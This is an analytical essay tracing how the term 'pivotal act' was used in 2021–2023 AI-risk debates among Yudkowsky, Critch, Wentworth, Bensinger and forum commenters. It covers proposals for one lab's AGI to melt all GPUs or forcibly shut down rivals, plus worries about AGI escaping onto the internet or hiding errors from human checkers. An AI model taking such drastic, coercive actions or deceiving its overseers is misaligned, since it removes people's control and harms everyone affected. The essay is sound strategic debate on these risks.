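The GPU example does not fully answer the commenter, because it requires an AI aligned well enough to release machines across the whole planet. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a huge alignment problem, bigger than that of the least difficult pivotal act he could see. A reader of the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why melting GPUs should be much harder than driving a car. The reader suggested that engineers could train the machines to recognise GPUs, give them simple rules for moving around, or control them remotely. Someone replied that the hard part is aligning the AI that builds the machines. The reader then suggested telling that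 AI little beyond physics and chemistry, and testing its designs in simulations and isolated environments before using them.

### Keeping the ban in place

Another LessWrong commenter asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government or a coalition to back the team that melted the GPUs. The commenter argued that without such backing, the nearest authorities would arrest the team, seize its AGI and force the team to use it for something else.

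Yudkowsky agreed that the example was unrealistic and said he used it for that reason. He added that if a team had nanomachines that could find and melt every GPU farm without hurting anyone, the team could probably melt other things, or threaten to, without much more difficulty. That would protect the team from arrest, but only by making it a military power that other governments would have good reason to fear.

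He also admitted that he could not see how anyone would get into this position in a world like the current one, even with alignment solved. He did not expect the owners of the big AI labs, or their governments, to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. The closest he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He thought the political problem was much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it either.

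The commenter had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act involved such a large political problem, and suggested that he mention it more often, for instance on the Arbital page. They worried that researchers might solve alignment by some miracle and the plan would still fail because nobody had worked on the politics. The criticism was fair, because the edited page covers in detail which acts would be important enough, but not how the people who carry one out would get permission or survive the reaction.

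The commenter also didn't think Singapore would be enough. Larger countries would be tempted to seize the AGI, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property. The reply was that threatening Singapore would look much less attractive if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

Others doubted that melting GPUs would stop AI development. One pointed out that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, can do much of the same work. The commenter remembered a paper from about five years earlier in which a group of CPUs had competed with the GPUs of the time, but wasn't sure which paper it was. One candidate came entirely from Intel employees, who were presumably biased. Chip designers could also study which features the nanomachines used to identify their targets and build an AI chip that escaped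 detection. To prevent this, the nanomachines might have to destroy many more kinds of chip. That would slow AGI further but do more damage, because supply chains and the rest of the economy also depend on those chips.

A third objection was about which computers to destroy. If the machines destroyed every computer above a certain speed, people could spread the work over many slower ones, as SETI@home did when it used volunteers' home computers to search for alien signals. The commenter asked why it should be dramatically easier to build an AI that destroys anything with more than a certain amount of computing power, "except humans, of course", than to solve alignment. To the commenter, setting civilisation back a generation seemed relatively straightforward, but destroying only some computers sounded very hard.

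The reply to the point about CPUs and redesigned chips was that the team might need to take further steps, but that anyone able to melt all the GPUs could take those steps too. If so, after melting the GPUs, the team would have to keep watching for new chips and new ways of combining old ones, and keep destroying them, until it was safe to lift the ban.

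## April to June 2022: forcible shutdown becomes the usual example

In November 2021, Yudkowsky used melting GPUs to illustrate how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. By the following spring, some people were treating something like it as a plan. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, reported that dozens of people had given him the same argument for using one project's AGI to shut down all the other projects by force. The people making it came from the rationalist community around LessWrong and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good.

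Some of them were exaggerating for fun. They would say that a lab should melt all the chip fabs as soon as it had AGI, but when Critch pressed them, they said they didn't mean it. At least a dozen were serious, and told him that the only moral thing for a lab to do was to shut down the other labs, and that only force would work. Critch did not think most people in either community agreed. He published his post on 19 April 2022 partly to answer those who were serious and partly to discourage the jokes, which could frighten anyone who took them literally.

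In the body of the post, Critch usually limits his criticism to pivotal acts "of the form" of a forcible shutdown, or to "invasive" pivotal acts. But his opening summary and closing paragraph both refer to "this 'pivotal act' philosophy", and two of his three main headings mention pivotal acts without qualification. He never mentions Arbital's definition or its examples of uploading and intelligence enhancement. A reader who first met the term here would probably conclude that a pivotal act is a forcible shutdown.

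Two commenters objected to this way of talking. One said it made no sense to call pivotal acts a philosophy, because nobody values them for their own sake. He or she said some people just think that one may be necessary, like other unpleasant things. The other thought that people needed a neutral term for discussing difficult options without provoking outsiders, and that Critch was spoiling the one they had.

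### The argument Critch rejected

Critch counted a shutdown as forcible if it violated, or threatened to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. This included hacking, destroying hardware and issuing threats, as well as nonviolent methods such as flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns to close competitors down by legal means.

The argument he kept hearing had three steps:

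1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore, once the first group believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, it should use the AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepted the first step. He also accepted the second, except that he would have said "the world" lets the other projects continue, not "the group". On his wording, governments and other companies might stop those projects, so the outcome would not depend only on what the first group does with its AGI. The third step follows only if nobody else will act in time, and the argument contains no reason to believe that.

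Critch expected AI companies to develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. The companies could demonstrate these to influential, neutral people who had not thought them possible or worrying, and those people could then help to regulate AI. He said there were many viable ways to do this without one company doing all the work or making all the judgements. A commenter asked for three of them. The request was fair, because Critch shows that the third step doesn't follow but doesn't describe a regulation that would work.

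### Harm from the intention alone

Critch's other main argument was that planning a forcible shutdown does damage even if nobody carries it out. A lab with such a plan would need staff who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These staff would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would stop wanting to work with them. As the lab grew and people came and went, its members would also begin to distrust one another. New employees with more conventional opinions might look like potential traitors.

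If the lab did obtain a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. Critch thought this pressure would make them rash when a mistake could do the most harm. The AI itself might also be deceptive, or misaligned in a way nobody understood.

Critch also expected other labs to hear about the plan, for instance from departing employees, and to fear for their property and physical safety, since an operation against their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They would see that whoever finished first would control the future and get to apply their own theory of alignment. He thought this fear and rivalry would make labs more desperate and more willing to take risks.

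Critch offered this as a prediction and gave no example of a lab that had tried it. One commenter doubted that such a plan would speed up the race much, because AI companies already had many other reasons to race. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Critch's other points about distrust inside the lab and hurried use of the AI.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. Disabling the hardware seemed much better to him than explosives or mass brainwashing. But he opposed AI companies planning to build the shutdown technology themselves.

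Yudkowsky replied that humanity developing such capabilities sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to go and do it, or at least to first get dangerous virus research banned, which would be easier. He said he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch succeeded, but until then he considered the idea a fairy tale about what people wouldn't need to do in a better world. The two were closer on the odds than their tone suggests. Critch answered that he might take Yudkowsky's side if they could bet on it from outside the universe, but that it wasn't productive to give up on mainstream institutions.

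### One lab or all governments

The virus comparison came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Gain-of-function research can make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous. Scientists had demonstrated frightening results and people had proposed many ways to regulate the research, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth asked why demonstrations of AI should work any better. He thought AI would be harder to ban because its most important problems are harder to notice and companies can make much more money from it.

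One commenter suggested that, because states want to survive, a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government might alarm them more than a dangerous virus would. Another replied that COVID-19 had put great strain on both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease could threaten states too.

Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed problems with a plan for one lab to act alone without showing that they were worse than the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act improved the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without judging the intentions that had to come before it and the panic those intentions would cause.

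Wentworth's estimate of two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, is possible only if the governments' chance of success is one percent or less. If it were 5 percent, even a lab that was certain to succeed would have only 20 times their chance. Wentworth gave no figure for either chance.

He later softened his argument about governments. In a review of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, probably written in late 2023 or early 2024, he quoted his comment about gain-of-function research and said he should lose at least some "Bayes points" (credit for good prediction) for it. He still saw no sign of a coming ban on research into more capable AI, but governments had moved slightly closer to stopping such research over the previous year. This makes joint action a little more plausible, but his comparison still holds because he still thought a ban unlikely.

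In his comments, Wentworth still treated the unilateral shutdown as only one kind of pivotal act. He also wrote of a "multilateral pivotal act", which all the major governments would carry out together, whereas Critch's closing paragraph did not use "pivotal act" for both options.

Other commenters doubted that a lab acting alone would find it so easy. One asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs, since every government would regard it as an enemy and the factories would soon be making chips again. Someone replied that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act unless the team could also stop people from making new ones, much as Yudkowsky had said of the chip fabs in 2021. The first commenter thought this supported their point, because if the team had to become a world government to enforce the ban, building an AI that could do this safely might be nearly as hard as solving alignment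 completely.

A commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems gave a more practical reason for doubt. In their experience, thinking of a solution was less than 1 percent of the work, and the rest was making it function. Before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, but by 2022 some took a year or more. A superintelligent AI could design new machines quickly, but people would still have to build and test them, and competitors would notice.

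The commenter compared this with Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Its makers, probably two governments, knew exactly what their one kind of target was, but they destroyed only perhaps 10 percent of the centrifuges. To stop all rival projects, a lab would have to succeed against nearly every target, including ones it didn't know about. Another commenter replied that advanced nanotechnology would be more like living things, which copy themselves from simple ingredients, than like factory machinery. The response was that somebody still had to make the first working copy. These objections apply most strongly to a private lab working in secret. A lab with government backing could get components more easily and would have less to hide.

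The disagreement was also moral. One commenter compared a pivotal act to secretly releasing a harmless virus that made people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth preferred the analogy of a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. He thought somebody should obviously release such a virus if it worked as advertised, because official approval would take at least a decade and many people would die in the meantime. He sometimes advised people to think of themselves as villains, since heroes in fiction never sacrifice one bystander to save ten. His analogy assumes that the virus works, so it doesn't address Critch's worry about people who are sure that their own pivotal act will work.

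### If a lab happens to have the chance

The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a position between Critch's and Wentworth's. He agreed that people probably shouldn't found the "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company". But he thought that a well-meaning lab should perhaps act in the unusual case where it found itself able to build an AI that could destroy all its competitors' projects. Such a lab would have learned that AI can become powerful very quickly, that other labs are probably close behind, and that existing regulation was too weak to stop even its own project.

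He suggested encouraging a norm to that effect. He didn't expect it to speed up the race, because bad people would seize power with or without a norm, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. A lab might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but he saw this as an ordinary tradeoff between the risks of acting and waiting. Suppose the lab's AI has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned today and would have a 4 percent chance after six more months of work. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe during those months is less than about 6 percent.

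Alexander asked whether there was any reason to expect labs to be systematically biased when they made this comparison. A possible answer in Critch's post is that people who have spent years waiting to make a difference, and who fear that a rival will stop them, are likely to underestimate the risk from their own AI and overestimate the risk from everyone else's. A rival also can't easily tell whether a lab is one of the good ones. Alexander admitted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic categories, but didn't think a more complex account would change the calculation much.

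He also equated the ability to carry out a pivotal act with the ability to destroy every competing project. But under Arbital's definition, a lab that could upload fifty researchers could carry out a pivotal act even if it could not destroy any competing project.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a commenter proposed treating the choice as a matter of degree. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement without any political ability, and someone with unlimited political ability could rule the world without any AI, but neither is realistic. The commenter argued that any workable plan therefore needs some of both, and more of one if it has less of the other. The commenter added that shocks such as COVID-19 don't make politicians wiser but can change their priorities, so it helps to have relationships and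 plans in place beforehand. Critch liked the comment and said the discussion had been presenting the decision as either-or. He had considered writing about the trade-off himself, as one between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's boundaries and consent.

### Yudkowsky's wording in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky, of MIRI, posted *AGI Ruin* on 5 June 2022, less than seven weeks after Critch's post. In its sixth numbered point, he says that people must be able to trust an AI with a pivotal act, one that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI" and destroying the world with it. He could be describing just one kind of pivotal act, but a reader new to the term would naturally take the words as a definition, and they match the prevention sense.

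Yudkowsky says, as he had told Ngo, that one of the first groups to have AGI must use it to carry out the act. Arbital's definition, which he had agreed to revise less than seven months earlier, is broader. He keeps Arbital's image of a game, since the act has to be strong enough to "flip the gameboard", but he does not explain that other acts could also do that.

His example is again "burn all GPUs", which he now describes as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He can deny advocating it only if it is an overestimate, because if nothing easier would work, burning the GPUs would be the right plan.

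He also recommends testing proposed ways of aligning AI by asking how somebody could use them to align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, many clever ideas fail this test because the system they would produce is either too weak for the job or no easier to align than before. The test is a reasonable way to check whether a proposal applies to powerful AIs. It also meant that anyone who followed his advice would think about a worldwide shutdown each time they assessed a new idea.

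### Why he thought no weak pivotal act exists

People often suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI should do only some task that seemed safe. In his fifth point, he says that nearly all such tasks either need much more dangerous abilities than they appear to or, more often, are safe but do nothing to stop other labs.

A weak pivotal act would avoid both problems. An AI would carry out the act while still too weak to be dangerous, and the act would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people cannot already do without the AI. Yudkowsky argues in his seventh point that no such act exists and that there is no reason to expect one.

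He argues that people can't currently stop every dangerous project, because those who run the projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone who might try to make them. An AI that changed this would have to do something its users were not even close to working out for themselves. In his view, no AI able to do that is weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its designers have built in something that actively prevents it.

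Practice doesn't solve the problem either. Engineers can train an AI on a cheap and harmless task by letting it fail millions of times, but he knows of no such task that would teach it enough to save the world. The AI also couldn't practise the real task, such as burning all the GPUs, by failing a thousand times, because people would notice the first attempt.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had overlooked a middle range of ability. One suggested that an AI could be clever enough to help but not clever enough to deceive people while its builders kept it isolated. It would write a textbook on alignment, which human experts would check. The commenter thought the combined ability of ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for 20 years would probably be enough. That is 200 years of work, compared with the 500,000 that Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers could do in a year. Yudkowsky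 had already told Ngo that an AI able to solve alignment would need dangerous abilities. The disagreement is about whether experts can recognise a correct answer they couldn't have found themselves, and whether an AI at that level could hide a mistake from them.

Paul Christiano, who years earlier had disputed the Arbital proposals for limited AI, also wrote a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*. One was that a pivotal act by an aligned AI might not be the only way to prevent unaligned AIs.

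Much of Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the prevention sense. One of his reasons is that stopping every other AGI from coming into existence takes a great deal of power. That seems right, but an act can be pivotal on Arbital's definition without stopping any of them. Suppose a narrow AI that understood only human genetics found a safe way to produce people much more intelligent than anyone alive, and their work on alignment raised the chance of a good future from 10 percent to 90. No such AI exists, and the people might grow up too late to help. But to rule this out, Yudkowsky would need an argument about genetics and time, not just about the difficulty of stopping rival projects.

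The sense of urgency also depends on the assumption that a single project will get far ahead of the rest. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that many alignment researchers did not expect this. They expected warning signs and smaller disasters before any AI could destroy the world. For them, the equivalent of a pivotal act was a long effort by many people to keep the safer projects ahead and catch failures early. On this view, researchers who rarely discussed pivotal acts were not necessarily avoiding the subject.

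### Critch's pivotal processes

Critch developed a similar idea in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published on 17 June. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists but drew the opposite lesson, that if any single act powerful enough to save the world is unsafe, nobody should encourage a single lab to attempt one. He wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky wanted labs to plan to burn other people's GPUs, but thought readers could easily get that impression.

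He now described a pivotal act as one large, world-changing act sufficient to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. This is broader in one way than the target of his April post, because he left out force and rival projects. But he required the act to come from one agent, such as a person, an institution or an AI. If several states and companies each did part of the work to produce the same result, he called their combined effort a pivotal process. He called the result itself a pivotal outcome, however people achieved it.

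Critch's example was an "AI immune system". The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if many institutions separately designed, built and installed the parts. He asked readers to assume that the system would make the world safe, because he wanted to discuss only how people might bring it about.

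Critch argued that a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece. It would also be easier in one respect, because nobody would keep causing alarm by seeming to plan a drastic change alone. A lab would not have to fill its staff with people who think like "villains", in Wentworth's phrase. A chief executive might reasonably worry that employees willing to violate other companies' boundaries would one day turn on their own company. Critch did not predict that humanity would manage the necessary coordination.

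Yudkowsky replied that Critch's system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left out the details. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten all the world's software. He also asked about the world dictatorship that would run the pulse devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are, and argued that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was really less scary until Critch was less vague. He mentioned George Orwell's "Politics and the English Language", an essay on how vague political language hides brutality.

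This was a strong objection to the example, because equipment that disables other people's computers is coercive whether one company installs it or thirty governments do. A commenter added that they didn't know whether anybody could build such a pulse device without explosives. If not, the network might consist of missiles, and a system based in the United States might have to fire one at a suspected AI in China or Russia.

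Other commenters asked whether the system could work. If its detectors were unreliable, it would shut down computers that weren't running rogue AIs or miss some that were. If engineers never updated the detectors, they would have to make them reliable before seeing the newest AIs. If they did update them, an AI could attack the people and software delivering the updates. A security specialist explained how to isolate the most important parts of such a system, but said nobody had defined what evidence of a rogue AI would look like.

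But Yudkowsky's reply does not rule out advantages to acting together. A country that helps design a system has less to fear from it than one whose computers are destroyed without warning. Critch could have made this point with a less forceful example, such as an agreement that let every member inspect the others' largest computing centres. He would then have had to explain what happened to countries that refused to join.

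### Bensinger's case for keeping both options

In the comments, Rob Bensinger, who had edited the Arbital page, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but didn't want people to stop considering pivotal acts. He thought it was worth looking for acts that were less destructive than melting GPUs and easier to align an AI for. He supported choosing a process if that turned out to be the most promising option, but he expected something quicker and more local to be necessary. He also worried that a plan with many participants would have more ways to fail, and that its complexity would hide the flaws.

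He especially opposed making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Somebody might think there is only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one. But if it does, nobody will have prepared if people have spent years treating the subject as villainous. He thought such a person should promote processes while also reducing the stigma around acts.

Bensinger distinguished two ways a project can be safer. An extra approval step may make the project itself less likely to do harm, but it may also delay the project until somebody less careful destroys the world. He compared this with the US regulator's restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. They reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the shortage of testing did much more harm.

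The commenter debating Bensinger gave a 2 to 5 percent chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution. Bensinger gave about the same chance that a pivotal process would save humanity. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously, while saying how unlikely they thought it was. The commenter thought they disagreed mainly about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. Bensinger said he didn't believe in sudden change in general, but he expected AGI in particular to be a new kind of invention, with abilities that would carry over from one science to another.

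The same commenter complained that the definition of "pivotal act" excluded gradual approaches, such as getting a fifth of AI developers each year to start taking safety seriously. This is only partly true. The definition does exclude contributions that are small on their own, like the card that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent. But if a campaign of many such contributions raised the chance to 90 percent, the campaign as a whole could meet the definition, which doesn't limit how many people or years are involved. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which somebody posts a comment on LessWrong that changes the discussion and, much later and very indirectly, leads to a solution. The comment would have made a huge difference to the future, but anyone who called it pivotal in advance would be relying on the kind of indirect chain of events that the definition is meant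 to rule out.

### One example in place of the category

The table shows how four uses of the term apply to the same acts. For Critch's April post, it is based on the looser passages, where "pivotal act" refers to what he opposes.

| Act | Arbital since November 2021 | Critch in April 2022 | Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin* | Critch in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's AGI destroys its rivals' hardware and blocks new projects until researchers solve alignment | Pivotal | Pivotal | Pivotal | Pivotal |
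| One lab's AGI uploads fifty researchers, who work on alignment | Pivotal | Not pivotal | Not pivotal unless it leads to stopping other projects | Arguable |
| One lab uses its AGI to persuade every rival, honestly, to stop until researchers solve alignment | Pivotal | Not pivotal | Pivotal | Pivotal |
| Governments jointly enforce a ban until researchers solve alignment | Pivotal | Not pivotal | Not pivotal, because no AGI carries it out | A pivotal process |

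A lab destroying its rivals' hardware is the only example that fits every use of the term "pivotal act". People who used the term differently could all discuss this example without noticing that they disagreed, which may be one reason it became the usual one. It was also easy to picture and remember.

Critch and Yudkowsky narrowed the term in different ways. Yudkowsky limited what the act must achieve but left the method open, except that it had to use an AGI. Critch attacked one method in April, and in June he limited who could carry out the act. A reader of all three texts could easily combine these limits and conclude that a pivotal act is one lab using its AGI to stop everyone else by force.

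On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on *AGI Ruin* took Yudkowsky to be telling the first AGI developers to do something as drastic as melting all the GPUs, and feared that somebody might try it with a misaligned AI and that the suggestion made people in AI safety look like supervillains. Another commenter understood the plan as taking over the world to stop anyone else from building AI, and warned of permanent totalitarian rule. Under Critch's June post, a commenter who was fairly sympathetic to pivotal acts described "the stereotypical pivotal act" as one that leaves nobody else with the hardware to build an AGI.

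These comments are a small sample from people who chose to join an argument, so they can't show how most readers understood the term. The narrower use also began before 2022. Critch was responding to things people had already said to him, and the 2021 conversations had already made melting GPUs familiar. Not everyone adopted the narrower use, and Wentworth and Bensinger kept using the phrase more broadly. But it lasted until at least November 2023, when Mayer complained about this kind of reading in *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*.

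People who called a lasting shutdown a pivotal act were using the term correctly. Arbital had always listed preventing all hostile superintelligences as an example, and a shutdown that held until researchers solved alignment would be one way to do that. But it was a mistake to treat shutdown as the only example, because anyone who did could accept Critch's objections to sabotage and believe they had rejected pivotal acts altogether. Most of those objections concern the fear and hostility caused by planning to attack other people's property. A lab that planned only to upload its own researchers might still alarm its rivals by gaining an enormous lead, but it would not need to hire people willing to destroy its rivals' computers.

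## June 2022: should the meaning be defended?

Two days after Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, Raymond Arnold asked LessWrong's readers to stop broadening the term "pivotal act". His post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, is dated 7 June 2022 in *Pivotal Acts*, the site's index of posts on the subject. Most of the post quotes the Arbital page, which he urged people to read in full. He had some complaints about Yudkowsky's definition but didn't list them. His point was that people who argued with MIRI's circle without reading the page might find the argument confusing.

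The only misuse he named was one he had seen, in which people called something a pivotal act because it would delay AGI for a few years or decades. He didn't mention forcible shutdown, which Critch had attacked in April, or the narrower wording in *AGI Ruin*. The delay sense is closer to what Yudkowsky had originally feared, because it broadens the term. Many ordinary measures slow AI down a little, and anyone who wants to make one sound important can always argue that the delays will add up.

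### When a delay is pivotal

Arnold didn't explain why a delay falls short. In the comments, Bensinger said a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a way to turn the extra years into a lasting good outcome, such as a second plan that needs only six years. He said it can also be pivotal if people can extend it for as long as they need, for instance until they have solved alignment for an AI that acts on its own judgement.

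Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good future, and governments halt AI development for six years. If nobody makes good use of the time and the labs resume where they stopped, the chance is still 10 percent and the halt is not pivotal. In Yudkowsky's metaphor, the dealer has only turned over the cards more slowly. But if the halt lets researchers complete a plan that raises the chance to 90 percent, it is pivotal. Let *q* be the probability that they complete the plan in time. Then

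P(win) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*.

The chance of winning rises only to 18 percent if *q* is 10 percent, but it rises to 50 percent if *q* is 50 percent, which many people would call a drastic improvement. So one halt can be pivotal while another of the same length, enforced in the same way, is not, and the people who arrange a halt may not know which kind they have.

The commenter whose favourite pivotal act was a ten-year delay spent on alignment passed part of this test. They had a use for the time and a reason to expect progress, but gave no reason to think ten years would be enough.

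Bensinger said that the pivotal acts he had seen from Yudkowsky could all last as long as necessary. He liked this because people are often wrong when they assume they can do something very new within a certain number of years. If the plan takes nine years instead of six, a six-year halt ends three years too early. With an open-ended halt, researchers need to succeed eventually, but not by a particular date.

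But an open-ended halt works only if it lasts. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that some country breaks the ban, the ban has an 83 percent chance of lasting six years and only a 40 percent chance of lasting thirty. Bensinger's preference therefore depends on predicting how well a halt will be enforced instead of how research will go. It makes most sense for something like Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines, if nobody could evade them, and less sense for a treaty that governments can leave.

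Arnold replied that the people he was complaining about had no solution to go with their delay. When he pointed this out to them in person, they "kinda had an 'oh....' reaction", as if they hadn't realised they needed one. If he read them correctly, they learned from a conversation about the word that delay wasn't a complete strategy. This is some evidence that guarding the term is useful, but Arnold was recalling a few private conversations, and he might have got the same reaction by asking what would happen after the delay.

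### Whether to drop the term

One critic replied to Arnold that people thinking about AI risk would gain more by abandoning "pivotal act" than by using it correctly. The critic thought the term artificially divided a continuous range of actions and nudged people to think of heroic deeds, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways.

The critic called this a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Reducing the risk from AI is messy. Imagining nanomachines that destroy GPUs is more appealing because the story is clear and specific, but the critic thought that saving the world this way would be harder than the original problem.

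Arnold didn't necessarily disagree, and said he was confused about how to think about pivotal acts and AI strategy in general. But he thought that people who disliked the idea should avoid the term rather than weaken its meaning. This is a good answer even for critics of pivotal acts, who need the term to have a stable meaning so that others know what they are rejecting.

Arnold also thought the idea was right that humanity has to leave the acute risk period somehow. Many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't achieve this, and many wouldn't even in combination. He thought it plausible that no single act had to do everything, but he wanted plans that could work, either alone or as part of a set. The critic agreed that asking what safe outcome a plan implied was valuable, but mostly rejected the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up.

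Small changes can add up in principle. Suppose again that humanity starts with a 10 percent chance of a good future, and that each new safety measure removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. The first measure raises the chance to only 14.5 percent. No single measure is close to pivotal, but after 43 of them the chance is 90 percent, the same improvement as in the example of the successful six-year halt.

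However, this works only if the measures don't all fail together. Suppose each one relies on AI companies obeying the law, and there is a 50 percent chance that some company breaks the law and destroys the world. Then no number of such measures can raise the chance of a good future above 50 percent. Arnold and the critic could both be right, but about different sets of plans. To tell who is right about a particular set, people would have to look for weaknesses that its plans share.

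### Layers of safety or a few large events

Bensinger disagreed with the critic more strongly than Arnold did. He thought AGI would destroy the world by default and that various deliberate actions could prevent this. He didn't think humanity would get from 2022 to an excellent future without major actions or events. He expected humanity to die unless somebody used new technology to stop AGI systems from spreading.

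He also thought the critic's objections were too general. Most complex problems may not have sudden solutions, and most heroes may make little difference. But he argued that if humanity is in an exceptional situation, a rule about typical situations won't reveal that, and people who rely on it too much will die.

The critic replied that this misrepresented the objection, which was about where most safety comes from, not whether heroic acts ever work. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points, adding layers of protection and keeping one failure from causing another. The critic granted that firefighters might save a plant by providing emergency cooling, and that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and shutting down the reactor safely. But most plants don't stay safe that way, and the critic expected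 the same to be true of AI.

The comparison is strongest if AI causes smaller accidents before it can cause extinction. Engineers can study a reactor accident and add whatever protection was missing. If the first serious failure of an AGI killed everyone, nobody would be left to do this, so the layers would all have to work the first time.

The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts, or at least pivotal events, from the past three billion years. Bensinger thought a lack of examples would prove very little, because AGI is new and its effects depend on facts about computer science and how engineers work, not on how large the effects of unrelated developments were. The closest precedent he mentioned was the arrival of human intelligence, which he considered only weakly similar. It fits neither side's case well, because it was sudden on a scale of three billion years but too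 slow for any one generation to notice.

Bensinger showed that history can't settle the question, but not that AGI is an exception. His case for an exception depended on his claims that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth route leads to safety. He stated both in this exchange without arguing for them at length.

The critic thought the second claim conflated two ideas. The critic found the first, that no smooth path to a good future exists, highly implausible. The second, that such paths exist but humanity won't follow one without deliberate effort, seemed plausible. Some pressure towards safety might arise anyway. As AI becomes more powerful, developers may want some kinds of alignment because aligned systems perform better and alignment research helps them build competitive products. The critic didn't think this pressure would be enough by itself, but thought various pressures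 could become strong enough without any event that people recognised as important at the time.

The critic instead proposed that researchers first decide which direction they wanted the world to move in, then consider what might push it that way, such as profit or the usefulness of a technology. Next, they would consider who or what could apply that pressure, such as a single engineer, a whole culture or a useful mathematical theory. The critic recommended comparing many such combinations and choosing the best.

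Bensinger suspected that this kind of approach seemed easier mainly because it was vague. He agreed that people can become specific too soon, but thought effective altruists had mostly made the opposite mistake, avoiding tradeoffs and unpleasant facts by refusing to describe particular events. He thought pivotal acts seem so hard because people can see what they would involve. He may be right about some gradual plans, but a gradual plan doesn't have to be vague. Its supporters could estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk and identify what would make several fail at once.

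Another commenter suggested a map on which AI becomes more capable towards the top. At the bottom, everything is safe but nothing is amazing. Near the top, almost everything is black, meaning that disaster is unavoidable, except for a few bright green points that only thin, zigzag paths reach. The commenter thought that staying on those paths would mostly mean not building AGI. Even perfectly gradual steering could fail nearly every time on such a map, so the critic's argument requires safe paths to be fairly wide as well as smooth.

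Someone else thought Bensinger's pessimism assumed that all AIs would share the goal of destroying humanity, and that it relied on a narrow idea of who counts as humanity's descendants. Bensinger denied both. He expected an AI's goals to be more or less random by default, and thought most random goals would lead it to destroy humanity, so the AIs wouldn't need to agree on anything. His idea of a win also went beyond keeping present-day humans alive. He hoped for an "awesome posthuman future", and would count it as a massive existential catastrophe if people locked in their current, flawed understanding of what is good.

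### Sharp categories

The critic thought this artificial break was one example of Bensinger and Yudkowsky's tendency to divide continuous scales into two categories. In the critic's account, they first separate pivotal acts from all others, then call systems "strong" if they can perform pivotal acts and "weak" if they can't, and conclude that tools for understanding weak systems won't work on strong ones. The critic thought that several such steps left very little in their argument that could vary by degrees.

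*Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong post, lists pairs of this kind, including weak acts and pivotal acts. In what it calls the "Discrete World", a weak AI won't kill anyone but can't help solve alignment, while a strong AI could help but will kill people by default if it is unaligned. Alignment methods that work on weak AI usually fail on strong AI. The post also points out that a scale can be continuous in one respect but not in others. For instance, AI might improve steadily while its ability to apply what it knows to new areas jumps.

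The Arbital definition only picks out large increases in the probability of a good future. That probability is continuous, and a large increase can happen gradually, just as a child can become tall without a sudden change in height. Although the term divides acts into two groups, concluding that AIs must also divide neatly into those that can help and those that can't requires separate evidence.

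One way to tell whether a disagreement is only about a word is to stop using the word. Yudkowsky recommended this in *Taboo Your Words*, comparing it to a party game in which players describe baseball without saying "bat" or "hit". Without the term "pivotal act", Bensinger and the critic would still have disagreed about whether safety depends on a few large events or many smaller improvements, and about what researchers should work on.

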